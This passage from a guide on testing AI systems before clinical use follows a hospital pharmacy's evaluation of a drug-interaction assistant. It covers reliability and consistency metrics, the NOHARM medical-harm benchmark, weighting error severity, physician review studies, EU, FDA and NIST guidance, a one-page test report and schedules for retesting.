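The formula for outcome consistency was wrong too. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the corrected score for that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they split evenly. In the pharmacy's repeat test, system A gave 162 questions the same result in all five runs, 18 split four to one and 20 split three to two:

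(162 × 1 + 18 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) ÷ 200 = 0.85

The old formula gave zero to every task without unanimous results, so system A would have scored 162 ÷ 200, or 0.81. Princeton's *Methodology* still gives the old version, so anyone who copies it would get the lower figure.

### Whether one reliability score is enough

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score, which makes it easy to rank agents and track trends. They leave safety out of the score because an average can hide a catastrophe in 1% of cases behind good behavior in the other 99%. They also advise readers to look at the individual metrics, and the pharmacy's results show why.

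System A got 86% of questions right in their original wording and 84% right in the three new wordings. Its robustness to rewording is 84 ÷ 86, or 0.98, which is nearly perfect. The metric compares two averages, so it doesn't reflect the flip rate of 25%.

Predictability can mislead in a similar way. It is 1 minus the Brier score, so putting the same useless label, "86% confident", on every answer would score 0.88 on the pharmacy's test, higher than any agent on the tracker. Consistency is not a sign of accuracy either. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others.

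The overall score partly measures accuracy, although the researchers designed the metrics to be independent of it. The six agents with the highest reliability scores are also the six most accurate. Setting a minimum for each measure that matters protects a buyer better than relying on the overall score, because a good score on one measure can't then make up for a bad score on another.

There is some evidence that reliability is still improving, and a vendor might argue from this that a separate test will soon be unnecessary. Calibration has improved noticeably, recent models break fewer rules, and scores on τ-bench have risen moderately. The gains also look larger when measured by distance from a perfect score. The lowest and highest overall scores on the tracker are 0.69 and 0.87, so the better agent falls short by less than half as much.

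Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate system would also be reliable, but no current agent is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. A hospital buys a particular version of a product, so an upward trend across the industry doesn't show that this version meets the limit.

### Reporting how bad the errors are

Two systems with the same error rate can differ greatly in the harm they do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measures the harm from medical advice. Its test, NOHARM, has 100 real requests that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, altered to protect patients. It also includes ten variants of each request, with extra or changed details that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

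For every case, the team listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale. Recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one counts as an error. An error is severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

The latest version, with results from 2026, covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Each system made an error that could cause severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools did best. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a test that checked only whether each recommendation was correct would have missed most of them. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system did better than that, but this baseline is easy to beat because each case came from a doctor who thought the patient needed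 specialist advice.

Wu and colleagues describe the percentages as indicators for the selected cases, so they are not forecasts of injuries. They also note that their automatic grader often counted advice as missing when a model had implied it without stating it. Results for variants of the same case were correlated, at between 0.5 and 0.85, so by the design-effect formula the 1,100 tasks carry only about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. The researchers allowed for this in their intervals.

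To rank systems, NOHARM gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Princeton's safety score uses 0.25, 0.5 and 1, a ratio of 1 to 2 to 4. Suppose two systems each answer 160 questions:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Mild errors | 7 | 14 |
| Moderate errors | 2 | 2 |
| Severe errors | 1 | 0 |
| All errors | 10 | 16 |
| Weighted total, 1 : 2 : 4 | 15 | 18 |
| Weighted total, 1 : 8 : 24 | 47 | 30 |

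The first system is better by the plain count and by Princeton's weights, but worse by NOHARM's. The data can't show which weights are right. Wu and colleagues chose theirs because the ranking of models stayed stable when they varied the weights slightly. That is sensible for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones. An evaluator should therefore publish the counts by severity and let readers apply their own weights. Severe errors also need their own limit. If the hospital wants fewer than 1% of dangerous interactions to get a wrong answer, the pharmacy's 70 correct answers are not enough, because they are consistent with a true error rate of 4.2%.

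### What expert review adds

Vendors often answer such concerns by saying that a qualified person will check the output. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study of 101 practising physicians to test how well doctors use a model's advice. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, although not every doctor used it.

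The doctors nevertheless scored below the leading models working alone, because they often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The doctors' knowledge therefore added something the model lacked.

The scoring may explain part of the gap. Language models generated the list of possible actions, and a language model checked the plans against it, which could favour long, complete plans over a busy doctor's short one. The study also didn't measure how often doctors reject bad advice, and a hospital that makes a pharmacist responsible for checking relies on the pharmacist to do that. Omissions are probably the hardest errors for a reviewer to catch, because the text on the screen contains no mistake to notice.

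The pharmacy can measure how well its pharmacists catch errors by mixing known wrong answers into a training exercise. Suppose they catch 30 of 50, or 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. If system A's true error rate were 10%, a 60% catch rate would leave 4% of its answers wrong after review, but a 46% catch rate would leave more than 5%. Combining the unfavourable ends of both intervals is stricter than using a single 95% limit, but it shows that the pharmacy needs better evidence before relying on review to make this result acceptable. The exercise may also overstate the catch rate, because the pharmacists know it is a test and expect to find mistakes. After months of mostly correct answers, they may check less carefully.

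### What the law requires and what official bodies advise

None of the main official texts gives a hospital a pass mark. Most of them are also advice.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep performance consistent throughout the system's life. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article does not mention confidence intervals or repeated runs, so a provider could declare a percentage without any measure of uncertainty.

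The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026. It applies them to AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A hospital should ask the vendor which date applies to its product under the current text of the Act.

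US law requires clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before many medical devices can be sold, but it exempts some software that supports clinicians and lets them review the basis for its advice. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025 on devices that use AI, the FDA recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and discusses testing whether results repeat. The draft is more specific on both points than the binding European text.

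NIST's advice is voluntary too. In January 2026 it released a first draft of AI 800-2, its guide to automated testing of language models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of March. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. Its advice on repeated runs is weaker. According to Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to warn evaluators against presenting one run as proof of reliability.

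A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), may be more useful to a hospital that needs help designing its own test. It describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

An international network of government AI institutes completed its first guidance, NAAIMES (2026), in July 2026. The network's members include Britain, Japan, Kenya, the EU and the United States (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The guidance does not cover how to build an evaluation or how to interpret the results, the two things the pharmacist most needs. For the reliability of agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft and to Rabanser and colleagues.

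TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist of what researchers should disclose in medical studies of language models, including the model version, the prompts and settings, and how people judged the answers. Journals can require authors to follow it, but it has no legal force and sets no minimum number of runs. TRIPOD+AI, a related checklist for medical prediction models, specifically calls for confidence intervals.

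### A one-page report

*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes a minimum report for language models in software engineering, and most of it also applies in a hospital. The report includes the model version, provider, settings, prompts, date and time, number of runs, measures of quality and of how much results vary, confidence intervals, and cost.

His example shows why a report should also explain what each interval covers. He ran one of Google's Gemini models 30 times on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. Its average score was 93.35%, with a 95% confidence interval from 92.94% to 93.76%. That interval is for benchmark accuracy, but we can use his figures to estimate the wider interval for generalized accuracy. The 30 scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so run-to-run variation accounts for about 0.020 of the 0.062 total variance of one answer. Differences between problems account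 for the remaining 0.042. The standard error for generalized accuracy is therefore about 1.6 points, and its interval runs from about 90% to 97%, roughly eight times as wide as the one for benchmark accuracy.

The pharmacy's report could fit on one page. The intervals below are for new questions of the same kind.

| Item | Entry for system A |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Drug-interaction questions from ward staff about inpatients. A pharmacist answers those the system declines. |
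| Version and route | System A 2.4, through the hospital's web application, at the vendor's default settings |
| Dates | 5 October 2026 (three runs) and 12 October 2026 (two runs); rewordings on 13 October |
| Questions and clusters | 200, drawn at random from September's log, one per patient, so no adjustment for clusters |
| Marking | Three pharmacists marked the first run by majority vote and split on 28 answers. One pharmacist marked the rest. No model grader. |
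| Accuracy, first run | 172 of 200, 86% (81% to 90%) |
| Average accuracy, five runs | 860 of 1,000, 86% (82% to 90%) |
| Strict accuracy, five runs | 150 of 200, 75% (69% to 80%) |
| Strict accuracy, four wordings | 140 of 200, 70% (63% to 76%). Four runs with unchanged wording gave 76%. |
| Coverage | 160 of 200, 80% (74% to 85%), with the confidence threshold set on separate questions |
| Selective error | 10 of 160, 6.25% (3% to 11%). One-sided 95% upper limit: 10%. |
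| Severity of the 10 errors | 7 mild, 3 moderate, 0 severe |
| Dangerous interactions | 0 wrong of 70 in the first run. One-sided 95% upper limit: 4.2%. |
| Limits set on 1 September | Upper limit on selective error at most 5%: not met. Coverage at least 70%: met. |
| Known gaps | Only 20 questions about children. No questions with missing details. |
| Decision | Not released. Trial with every answer checked, then a new test with at least 336 answered questions. |

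A manager who reads only the accuracy row would see a respectable 86% and miss the reasons the hospital isn't releasing the system, which are in the rows for strict accuracy and selective error. Another hospital can use the counts to recalculate everything with its own limits. The pharmacy should keep the questions private so it can reuse them, but give the vendor enough examples of the errors to fix them.

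### When to test again

The report describes system A 2.4 as it was in October, and the service can change without a new version number. Scores can also depend on whether the system is tested by hand or through the automated interface. For every clinical product that Wu and colleagues tested both ways, scores were lower by hand, although the test dates also differed. One company said it was in the middle of an update and asked for a repeat test.

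The hospital's contract should require the vendor to announce any change to the model, its instructions, the documents it searches or the confidence threshold. Any of these changes can affect the answers, so the hospital should retest the system after each one. It should also retest after changes of its own, such as opening a children's ward, letting nurses act on answers that a pharmacist used to check, or adopting a new dosing guideline that makes some reference answers wrong.

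After a minor update, the pharmacy doesn't need to repeat the full test. It can rerun its old questions several times and compare each question's results with the earlier ones, which should reveal any large deterioration within a day. For a new underlying model or a new use, it needs new questions and the full acceptance limit, particularly if the vendor has used the earlier errors to improve the system. Similarly, the FDA can authorise certain future changes to an AI device in advance. The manufacturer must describe the changes, explain how it will test them and assess the risks.

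Some changes are unannounced, so the pharmacy also needs its monthly random sample of marked answers. Suppose an approved system has a true error rate of 3%, and the pharmacist marks 100 answers each month and raises an alarm if seven or more are wrong. There would be a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the error rate rose to 10%, the first monthly check would catch it 88% of the time. If it rose only to 5%, a single check would catch it 23% of the time, so the pharmacist should also add up the results over several months. After an alarm, the hospital can return to checking every answer while it finds out whether the system, the questions or the marking has changed.
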